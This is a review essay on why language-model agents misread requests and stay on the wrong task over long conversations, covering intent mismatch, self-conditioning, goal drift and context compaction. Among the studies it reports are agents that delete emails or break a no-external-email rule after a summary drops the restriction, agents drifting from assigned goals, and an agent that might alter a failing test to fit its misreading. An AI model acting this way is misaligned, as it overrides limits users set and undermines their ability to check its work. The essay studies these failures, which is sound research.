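In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues disagree with Laban and Hayashi about the cause. They argue that guessing early is a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. The model goes wrong because it guesses what a typical user would want, when the actual user wants something else. If the user then adds a detail without objecting to the guess, the model may take that as approval.

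They split the model's performance into two parts:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ is something the user might intend, and $R$ is the model's response. $P(I \mid C)$ describes how well the model infers the user's intention, and $P(R \mid I)$ describes how well it acts on it. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to $P(I \mid C)$. They argue that if the user has left something out, neither a larger model nor better training can recover it, because the information isn't in the conversation.

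Their remedy puts a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request, and the assistant works from that. The mediator follows short guidelines that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5% to 72.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 60.8% to 81.9%. Both had scored above 90% on complete instructions, so the mediator closed somewhat more than half of the gap. Simpler aids helped GPT-4o-mini much less. It scored 53.6% unaided, 54.7% with a summary of the conversation, 56.5% with a memory system and 73.9% with the mediator.

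This doesn't separate the two accounts, because the mediator both works out what the user wants and hides the model's earlier answers from the assistant. One example guideline from Liu and colleagues is for the mediator to collect details from the user only, "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples", which would be the right advice if the problem were reliance on earlier answers.

The formula also assumes that once the intention is settled, the rest of the conversation has no effect on the response. If so, repeating all the pieces at the end should have brought GPT-4o back to about 91%, but it reached only 76.6%. Blanking the replies without restating the request didn't restore performance either. Both the inferred intention and the old answers seem to affect the response.

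"Unreliability" describes the results more than their cause. A model that has to guess what the user means, and guesses differently each time, will do well in some runs and badly in others. A mismatch between what the user meant and what the model assumed could therefore produce the spread that Laban and Hayashi measured.

Training does seem to help, at least on this test. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), trained models that received maths problems in pieces reached 92–100% of their original score for the same pieces in one message, closing 75–100% of the gap. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a rise from 62.6% to 75.1% after training that also rewarded models for holding back when they didn't know enough to answer. The argument about missing information is sound for the early turns, when nobody could know what the user will add, but by the last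 turn the user has said everything and the model only has to use it.

### Newer models and users who change their minds

Laban and Neville returned to the question in July 2026 with newer models. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, had the simulated user do more than fill in gaps. The user could also revise a detail, such as moving a restaurant search from New York to Brooklyn, or switch to a related task, such as booking a table. Every conversation ended at a task from an existing benchmark, so the usual scoring still applied. These are the percentages for GPT 5.5:

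| | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two details arrive late | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two details change | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six events | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT 5.5 performed only slightly worse in maths and database queries when details arrived late, whereas the 2025 models had performed much worse. Part of the difference may be that Tack and colleagues held back only two details, while Laban and Hayashi split instructions as finely as they could. Li and colleagues kept the fine splitting and still found substantial losses in Luna and Grok 4.5. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also reports losses, whether or not the model could look things up in documents. It identifies an additional cause in systems that search,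 where splitting a question changes what the search returns.

The search and software tasks come closest to an agent's work, because the models used tools. Late details hurt search badly, but the drop on the software tasks, from 86% to 80%, is a difference of only three tasks out of 50. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero on the software tasks with all six events. Tack and colleagues attribute such collapses to agents using up their allowed tool calls, mostly on searching through files, so these zeros aren't evidence of a misreading.

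After each turn of the maths conversations, the researchers also asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time when the user gave two details late, 96% when the user changed two details, and 82% when the user switched tasks twice. On these short problems, it mostly kept up with the user until the task itself changed.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark focused on outdated requests. It treats a request as a set of requirements that the user can add to, delete from or replace. The researchers plant values that the user later replaces and constraints that the user later withdraws. They include a withdrawn constraint in the benchmark only if obeying it would make the model fail.

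Eight recent models completely solved 58–64% of the tasks when they got the final request in one message, but 18–26% in the hardest conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the length of these conversations alone lowered the scores. They gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message and kept the number of turns the same as in the changing conversations, but the user only confirmed in later turns that nothing had changed. The model scored 0.734, close to its 0.778 for a single message and far above its 0.469 when the request kept changing. The exception was maths, where it scored 0.667 with or without changes, compared with 0.952 for a single message.

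The control rules out length as the main cause, but it can't show how much of the loss comes from outdated requirements and how much from late ones. It gives the model the whole request from the start, which removes both the changes of mind and the need to guess.

Telling Qwen3.5-122B exactly what the user now wanted raised its score on conversations of medium difficulty from 0.367 to 0.549, still well short of 0.778. As with GPT-4o, the old conversation still lowered performance after the request was clear. Failure to drop old requirements accounts for only some of that harm. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often did leave out a deleted requirement, and that a common mistake in tool calls was to put a new value in the wrong place.

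Their remedy keeps a running list of the requirements still in force and removes any conclusions that depended on deleted requirements. It raised the score to 0.467, but when they repeated the comparison with equal computing budgets, an ordinary recap did about as well.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

A user who rejects an agent's work often doesn't know which part of the conversation the agent misunderstood. Starting over discards what the agent got right along with the mistake, and the agent may misread the request the same way again. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) proposes a method called Loci that estimates which interpretation was at fault and repairs only that one.

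It treats each interpretation as a constraint on what the user could want. Suppose a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant mistakenly records a departure *before* 6 p.m. The assistant also records, correctly, that the flight should be direct and cost under $300. It proposes a flight that meets all three recorded constraints, and the user says no.

Loci considers every other flight the user might have wanted and asks which constraints would have to be wrong if that were the one. The score for constraint $i$ is

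$$c_i = \sum_{x} b(x)\,\big[1 - \tilde{\ell}_i(x)\big]$$

where $b(x)$ is the probability that the user wants flight $x$, and $\tilde{\ell}_i(x)$ is 1 if that flight meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Flights that break several constraints get a low $b(x)$, because several mistakes are less likely than one.

Suppose four flights remain. Two break only the time constraint, one breaks only the price limit, and one breaks both the price limit and the requirement for a direct flight. If each recorded constraint has a 90% chance of being right and the flights start out equally likely, the simplest version of the method gives a 64% chance that the time constraint is wrong, a 36% chance that the price limit is wrong, and a 4% chance that the direct-flight requirement is wrong. The assistant then drops a constraint with a high chance of being wrong, asks the user about one with a middling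 chance, and otherwise carries on.

Morosini and colleagues tested this on games of Twenty Questions in which Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, it needed another 8.1 exchanges on average to reach the right answer with Loci, 20.2 if it checked its most recent interpretations first, and 41.8 if it started over. Llama was also worse than Loci at finding its own mistakes. When the assistant always checked the suspected constraint with the user, recovery took 41% fewer exchanges if Loci identified the constraint than if Llama did.

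Restarting was less wasteful in a second test, on conversations about things like hotel bookings, where it took 3.2 exchanges compared with 2.6 for Loci. Users in these conversations have few requirements, and they are easy to ask for again. Laban and Hayashi recommend a less wasteful restart, in which the user asks the model to gather everything the user has said so far and then takes that to a new conversation.

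Loci needs a list of possible intentions that includes the right one, which is realistic for flights but much harder for an open-ended request to build software. It also assumes that the user's intention stays the same throughout. It starts only after something reveals a failure, so nothing would have triggered it while the owner of the meme page was at lunch.

### Simulated users and agents at work

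Nearly all of these results depend on simulated users. The simulation seems sound, since Laban and Hayashi checked 200 conversations by hand and found that its errors had disadvantaged the model in under 2% of them. It is less clear that real users behave like the simulated user, which provides the next piece of information even when the model has just made a false assumption. Liu and colleagues object that this lets mistakes pass that a person might correct. The owner of the meme page, for example, noticed infinite scroll immediately.

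Real conversations can also be harder, because a person may give up or never think to mention a requirement, while the simulated user always supplies everything the model needs by the end. Laban and Hayashi therefore expect that their figures understate the problem. No one has run the same tasks with enough real users to tell which effect is larger.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of changing requests on an agent in a live environment, where Qwen3.5-122B used tools for jobs such as deliveries and travel bookings. Its average score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when requests changed, though it completed 19% of the tasks in full either way. The loss disappeared when the user restated the final request at the end. This result comes from only one model, but restating the request may work better for agents than the conversation tests suggest.

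In the experiments, the user states the missing requirement plainly, and models still often fail to use it properly. An agent working alone may get no such message for hundreds of steps unless it stops to ask. Meanwhile, its context fills with its own plans, code and notes, along with the results of actions it chose based on its interpretation of the task.

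## How an agent's own record keeps it on the wrong task

A language model chooses its next step by predicting what should follow the text in its context. A hundred steps into the job on the meme page, the context still contains the words "could we paginate?", but it also contains thousands of words about infinite scroll.

To a predictor, all those words are evidence about the task. That works well on text that people wrote, because whoever took the first steps of a job usually knew what the job was. An agent may only have guessed. Suppose a model that reads the request afresh puts the chance of numbered pages at 60% and of infinite scroll at 40%, and happens to start on infinite scroll. Suppose also that each later step is twice as likely in a job that calls for infinite scroll. If the model counts its own steps as evidence, the odds in favour of infinite scroll after five of them are

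$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 2^5 \approx 21$$

which is a probability of about 96%. The user has said nothing new in the meantime. All five steps followed from one guess, so they add no information about what the user meant.

No model does this sum explicitly, but several experiments have tested whether models behave somewhat as if they did.

### Planted mistakes in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that requires no planning or interpretation. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. Of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a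 mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

A constant error rate could produce that result, but the error rate also rose as the runs went on. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't count twice.

Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still below its starting level in the smaller models, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

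Using larger models fixed only the first problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the number of planted mistakes increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt also leads it to continue a pattern of mistakes.

Thinking before answering did fix it, at least for models trained to do so. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't have this effect. The thinking models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get tasks right rather than to continue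 the text.

Prompting models to check earlier work gave mixed results. Gemma3 models did better at first when told to re-verify the total on every turn, but the checks filled their context and their performance collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a good deal. This works for a running total because each step needs only the previous total, but a software project depends on decisions made much earlier.

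The researchers also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. The match is loose because it includes any failure where an annotator blamed earlier mistakes for a problem such as an overlong plan.

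Wrong totals are examples of careless work, and a model that continues the pattern gets more careless. A misreading leaves a different kind of record, because the agent on the meme page has worked carefully on infinite scroll. If it continued that pattern, it would keep working on infinite scroll with the same care.

### One wrong number carried forward

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) describes a closer parallel. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger one record at a time and numbered each line. Without interference, it made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one line in the model's history, at about step 100, raising its number by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still exactly ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later.

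The error persisted without growing, as a misreading can. That isn't surprising, since the task asked the model to carry its count forward and nothing else in the context gave the right number.

When Serval put a reminder of the correct number before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, irrelevant text before each message caused the model to lose count on its own in 15 of 20 runs, and Serval gave the correct number once, right after the first mistake. Five of the 15 runs never returned to the right count. Eight returned to it for at least five steps, but four of those later lost it again. With a reminder before every message, none of the 20 runs lost count, despite the irrelevant text. These reminders came from the experimenter, who knew the right number. When an agent has misread a request and the user is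 away, nobody is there to give such a reminder.

### How much one turn predicts the next

The same kind of persistence appears in behaviour that is harder to score than arithmetic. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied refusals, wrong factual answers and sycophancy, which means siding with the user's opinion. For each behaviour, they asked a model a series of related questions and recorded whether each reply showed it. They then treated the conversation as a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one.

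With + for a reply that shows the behaviour and − for one that doesn't, their measure is

$$P(+\mid+) + P(-\mid-) = 1 + \big[\,P(+\mid+) - P(+\mid-)\,\big]$$

The measure is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 across six datasets and three open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B), so a behaviour was on average 31 percentage points more likely after a reply that showed it than after one that didn't. Refusal persisted most. On one dataset, the models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time after an answer. Wrong answers persisted least, at about 1.12. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested only on wrong answers and sycophancy, scored between 0.99 and 1.40.

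Some of this persistence probably doesn't come from the record. Simhi and colleagues had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one dangerous question will tend to refuse a similar one even with no record of the first. When they shuffled the topics, most of the effect disappeared. They take this to mean that carryover needs a coherent conversation, but the similarity of adjacent questions could also explain the drop.

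A better test kept the question the same and varied what the model had done just before. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measure was still always above 1, ranging from 1.03 to 1.20 across the six datasets. The refusal figures were much lower than the 1.57 and 1.59 in the main results, but the two sets aren't strictly comparable because this test used questions that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

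In a Markov chain, the influence of one reply shrinks by the same factor each turn. A gap of 31 points falls to about 3 points after three turns. The researchers found that replies two and three turns back also had some influence of their own, so the actual effect fades more slowly, but a single reply still has little lasting effect. In an agent's trajectory, however, nearly every step belongs to the same task and repeats the same reading of it.

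### A portfolio manager with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goals rather than single replies. They put an agent in charge of a simulated investment fund and told it in its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Each stock served one of the two goals, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was following. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are all old models now.

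In one version, emails and news articles pushed the agent toward the other goal, and a firmly worded system prompt nearly eliminated drift. In a harder version, the agent's real goal was to reduce emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch back. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents failed to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, and even after 64 steps its only lapse was a slight failure to sell the old ones.

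In the version with pressure alone, an agent that starts well can keep pursuing the right goal by repeating what it did before. After a long profit phase, it has to do the opposite of nearly everything in its context to pursue that goal.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length made up of one repeated token. Drift was much lower, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main problem. Next they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. An agent that copied this pattern would produce nonsense and fail to trade. Agents failed more often when the history contained more nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to fail most here. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and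 colleagues call the result only suggestive. Using random strings also removed the record of what the agent owned, which could have harmed its performance in other ways.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models stuck to their assigned goal much better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit, then pressured them for 30 steps to care about emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed only small fluctuations.

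Then the researchers took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten more steps. The system prompt still contained the instruction to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the drift and generally increased it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

Two harder handovers used runs by GPT-4o-mini. It had followed instructions to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps, and should then have pursued profit for the next ten. In a fourth test, each model worked from its own record. It pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions, without announcing the change. The table shows which models reliably followed the current goal.

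| Model | Took over drifted run | Took over after 16 steps on emissions | Took over after 32 steps on emissions | Own record, goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
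| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

Models counted as not recovering had often recovered partly. After the 32-step handover, most models identified profit as the current goal and put each new quarter's budget into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. The drift score is in effect the share of the portfolio in the wrong stocks, so buying the right ones lowers it slowly. If an agent inherits 30 equal purchases of the wrong stocks and adds ten of the right ones, three quarters of its money is still in the wrong stocks.

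These agents seem to have understood the goal but left their earlier work in place, whereas GPT-4o mini, in the 2025 study, usually named the wrong goal when asked at the end. If an agent working on the meme page behaved like the newer models, it might add numbered pages to the search results once it understood the request but leave infinite scroll on the main page.

The wording of the instructions explains some of the failures. GPT-5-mini often failed to recover when the system prompt didn't explicitly state that the goal covered stocks already in the portfolio, but recovered consistently when it did. Most other models improved only a little with the clearer prompt. How well a model generally follows its system prompt explains less. Qwen3-235B was one of the worst at recovering from inherited drift, even though it was among the better models at following the system prompt over a contradictory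 user message.

Menon and colleagues repeated the handovers in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to go by medical need. Nearly all the models recovered. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that sorting a queue is simpler than trading and that the models' own values may matter. It may also help that an agent can reorder a queue at each step, with no old purchases to reverse. Each simulation had only five or ten runs per condition, and all the handovers used trajectories from one weak model, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the finding that a bad record can mislead an agent that would otherwise keep to its task.

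### When a summary replaces the request

In the cases so far, the original instructions stayed in the context as it grew. On long tasks they may not stay there, because the software running the agent may replace the context with a summary, as an early version of Codex did. Developers call this compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine well before the context is full. Anthropic recommends it at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

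Some designs, such as the one in *RECAP* (2026), keep the original task prompt and add the summary after it. In others, the summary replaces everything, so the only remaining statement of the task is the one the summarising model wrote.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of compaction with leading models on long tasks. In one of its tasks, an agent had to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The rules were to write an original implementation, not copy the original, and not use the internet. They appeared once, in the first message. The prompt for the compaction summary included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

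The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. Once a summary omits a rule, the next one has no source for it, so losses accumulate. Some of the rise may instead come from differences between models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.51, and the GPT models probably wrote most of the late summaries because they often needed 15 or more in a run.

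The agent kept its goal after compaction and could recover its progress by rereading its files. Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely depended on how early compaction happened. A benchmark that checks only the finished program wouldn't reveal the missing rules.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and checked whether 269 of the users' instructions appeared in the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of them. They dropped 6% of descriptions of what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work, and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. This fits the explanation that summaries keep what is needed for the next step. An agent can see from the code what the user wanted built, but the files don't record an instruction such as not to touch the login page.

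A missing instruction doesn't always change behaviour. In the rebuilding task, agents that broke the rules had started before the first summary, so losing the instructions can't have prompted them to start. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that a missing instruction can change behaviour. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. No model broke the rule with the full context, but 30% of runs did after compaction. For the five models whose summaries were checked by a judge, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't.

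Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in one of 15 runs with its own summary, and in eight of 15 with a summary by DeepSeek-V4. When Chen put the rule back into a summary that lacked it, GLM-5.1's violations fell from 60% to zero. The summaries were deliberately short, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, but it is clear enough that leaving out the rule caused the violations. Compliance hardly depended on the summary when a rule matched the models' training, such as protecting personal data, because agents fell back on their default behavior when an instruction was missing.

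Compaction can also create a misreading. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user told it only to continue, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had left out the restriction. In one session described in the paper, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent carried out the changed task competently.

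When the user repeated the restriction right after the summary, sessions with deletions fell to 13. The summary was the same in both cases, so the agent had a new instruction and an older account of the task that might contradict it.

For the meme page, a summary might read "add infinite scroll to the meme list; server function and tests done." An agent rereading "could we paginate?" might have considered numbered pages, but one that reads only the summary would not. Compaction also has an opposite effect, because it removes much of the agent's earlier output, and a shorter history reduced self-conditioning in the running-total task. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the user's own words stay in the context.

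### Planted errors and real misreadings

Most of the evidence for self-conditioning comes from experiments that give the model a history it didn't write, with errors planted in it. Planting the errors rules out hard material as the cause of both the early and late mistakes, but the model might never have produced such a history itself.

This could bias the results in either direction. A model might notice another model's mistake more easily than its own, because it wouldn't have made that mistake itself, or an unfamiliar history might mislead it more. When Arike and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue GPT-4o mini's trajectories, it bought some of the wrong stocks, which it never did when continuing its own, though most such differences were not statistically significant. In Menon and colleagues' tests, the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash went along with GPT-4o-mini's drift but dropped its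 own earlier goal at once when the system prompt changed. Those two tests differed in length and in much else. However, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 stuck to their own old goal, and Serval's model often failed to recover from its own miscounts. So a model's own record can keep it on the wrong task, but perhaps less strongly than the handovers suggest.

The more important difference is that these experiments had a right answer the agent could return to. GPT-5.1 could reread the instruction to maximise profit in its system prompt and see that the portfolio didn't fit. That conflict helped the better models recover, but an agent that rereads "could we paginate?" has no such conflict to notice, because infinite scroll arguably satisfies the request.

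For the same reason, thinking may help less with misreadings than with arithmetic. A thinking model can ignore its old totals and add correctly from the dictionary. If it ignores its old work and interprets the request again, it will get its usual reading. That helps if the first reading was an unlucky draw, as in the example where the model leaned 60% toward numbered pages, but not if infinite scroll is the model's usual reading.

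A direct test would be to give copies of an agent the same ambiguous request but different histories, some with work on infinite scroll, some with work on numbered pages and some with neither, and see which reading each copy adopted. Using histories from the agent's own earlier runs would avoid the problem of unfamiliar text. The test would also have to control what is on disk, because even an agent with an empty context would find the scrolling component, its tests and its documentation.

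## Which misreadings the environment can expose

An agent's record of its own work makes it more likely to continue as it began, but its context also fills with material it didn't write, such as error messages, test results, web pages and existing files. If this material conflicts with a wrong reading often enough, long tasks could be safer than short ones.

Agents do use such feedback. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) sorts by hand the successful runs of four differently trained versions of an agent on 36 command-line tasks. In 39–44% of the successes, the agent hit an error, then diagnosed and repaired it. In the others, it had anticipated the problem. Feedback can also overturn an assumption that many steps depend on, as when GPT-5 learned from one message that it had built a website in the wrong folder.

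Weak hints can add up too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread the request. It then finds a hint, say an unused style for page-number buttons, that is twice as likely to be there if it has misread the request than if it hasn't. The chance of a misreading rises to 33%, and two more independent hints of the same strength raise it to 67%. An agent that reads hundreds of files and outputs could easily find three such hints.

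### When an observation can correct a reading

All of this depends on one condition. An observation can correct a reading only if the right reading and the wrong one predict different observations. Bayes' rule shows by how much. If $W$ means that the reading is wrong, $R$ that it is right, and $o$ is what the agent observes, then

$$P(W \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(o \mid W)\,P(W) + P(o \mid R)\,P(R)}$$

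Suppose again that the reading is wrong with probability 0.2. The agent writes tests from its own reading, and they pass 95% of the time whether that reading is right or wrong, because they only check that the code does what the agent intended. The user has also written tests, which pass 95% of the time if the reading is right but only 10% if it is wrong.

| Result | Chance if the reading is right | Chance if it is wrong | Probability of a misreading afterwards |
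|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's tests pass | 95% | 95% | 0.20 |
| Agent's tests fail | 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| User's tests pass | 95% | 10% | 0.03 |
| User's tests fail | 5% | 90% | 0.82 |

For the last row, the calculation is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, divided by $0.18 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.22$.

Writing more tests of the first kind doesn't help expose a misreading. If the agent writes two hundred and reports that they all pass, the code is much more likely to work, but the probability of a misreading is still 0.2.

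Even a failure of the user's tests is less informative if the agent often writes faulty code. Suppose ordinary bugs cause the tests to fail 40% of the time when the agent has understood the task correctly. A failure raises the probability of a misreading to only 36%, so the agent would be right to look for a bug first. As agents make fewer execution errors, a failed test becomes better evidence that they misunderstood the task.

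The calculation also assumes that the agent has considered the right reading. If numbered pages never occurred to it, it has in effect given them a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. The agent will then explain each surprise in some other way, for example as a bug or an outdated test, and may even change the test.

### Feedback on the meme page

Most of the feedback that the agent gets while it builds infinite scroll would be the same if the owner had wanted infinite scroll.

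| Feedback | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages | The server function crashes | An execution error |
| The agent's own tests | Scrolling loads twenty more memes | Whether the code fits the agent's reading |
| Tests that existed before the request | A test can no longer reach the links at the bottom of the page | A conflict with something people wanted earlier |
| Other work by the user | The archive page already has numbered pages | What the user probably means by "paginate" |
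| Tests written for this request | Opening page 3 shows memes 41 to 60 | Whether the agent's reading matches the user's |

The rows differ in whether somebody's intentions helped produce the feedback. A crash depends on the code and the machine, while a test the owner wrote depends on what the owner wants. The archive page also depends on what the owner wants, but a little less directly.

The archive page helps only if the agent opens it. An agent chooses which files to read based partly on how it interprets the task. One that is building infinite scroll will probably look at the meme list and the scrolling library, where little conflicts with infinite scroll. So the hints that could add up over a long task may be in files the agent has no reason to open. To check its interpretation, the agent would have to ask what it would expect to find if it had misunderstood, then look for that.

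### Recovery when the checks contain the goal

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026; not the Liu team that tested the mediator) measured recovery under nearly ideal conditions. They built seven simulated businesses, including a logistics firm and a factory, and generated 1,050 tasks in which later work depends on earlier results. Five models attempted every task: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. Programs checked the agents' work against the business rules and gave a reason for any failure.

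The researchers measured a task's size by the number of tokens in the tool calls and results of a successful reference run. Sizes ranged from 64,000 tokens to about a million. The table shows what happened to goals that had failed a check.

| Size of task | Later passed | Checked again, never passed | Never checked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 88.7% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 128K | 82.6% | 11.0% | 6.5% |
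| 256K | 80.5% | 12.7% | 6.8% |
| 512K | 79.7% | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| 1M | 74.1% | 15.8% | 10.1% |

For all five models, recovery was lower on the largest tasks than on the smallest. When the researchers counted only the first seven retries, the drop ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Grok to 22.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents seldom ran out of retries. On the largest tasks, 24.7% of failed goals had no pass and fewer than seven retries, while only 2.3% had seven retries without a pass. Agents also gave up on whole tasks. Among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, 54.0% of those on the largest tasks had met less than a quarter of the goals with more than half of the allowed tool calls left, compared with 2.4% on the smallest tasks. In the three-state model, this would mean the recovery rate falls as tasks grow. But Liu and colleagues compared different tasks, and the larger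 ones link more pieces of work, so some errors may have been harder to repair.

These errors were failures to meet goals that the task had specified, and none was a misread request, as far as the study's categories show. Whoever wrote the checks knew the goal, so the checks correspond to the user's tests in the worked example. Even with these checks, agents on the largest tasks left about a quarter of the failed goals unrepaired, and most requests to a coding agent don't come with them.

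In one of the simulated businesses, which runs social media campaigns, agents ran scripts that finished without an error, but the next stage rejected some of the output they submitted. The rejection rate rose from 3.4% on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest. Most rejections concerned which earlier posts the work had to draw on or how heavily an audience had already been targeted. Agents could tell from the script that the calculation had run, but only the next stage checked whether the output met these requirements.

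Feedback of this kind can also make up for some of what compaction removes. After the software replaced part of the context with a summary, agents sometimes needed an earlier result that was now missing. In those cases, their work passed its first check 77.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the result was still in the context. After further attempts the rates were 89.8% and 91.8%, though the agents with missing results needed twice as many extra checks. They could look up a lost result in the simulated business, but an agent can look up a lost user instruction only if somebody saved it.

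### First mistakes in 2,518 runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes that arose naturally. The researchers collected 2,518 runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks, 565 on problems in software repositories and 102 on analyses of biological data. The command-line and repository runs used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2, all since replaced by newer models. Human annotators found the first mistake in each run, and the researchers released a selection of the labelled runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

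Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake, but the rate varied widely by type of task. In software repositories, agents overlooked the mistake in their written reasoning 76% of the time, yet they solved 72% of the tasks. On command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In a repository, a failing test can expose an error the agent missed, and a passing test then confirms the repair. On the command-line tasks, an agent that noticed a problem often could not reliably tell whether it had fixed it. This explanation fits the worked example, since people other than the agent wrote many of the repository's tests. But the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty, and the researchers describe the recovery figures as directional.

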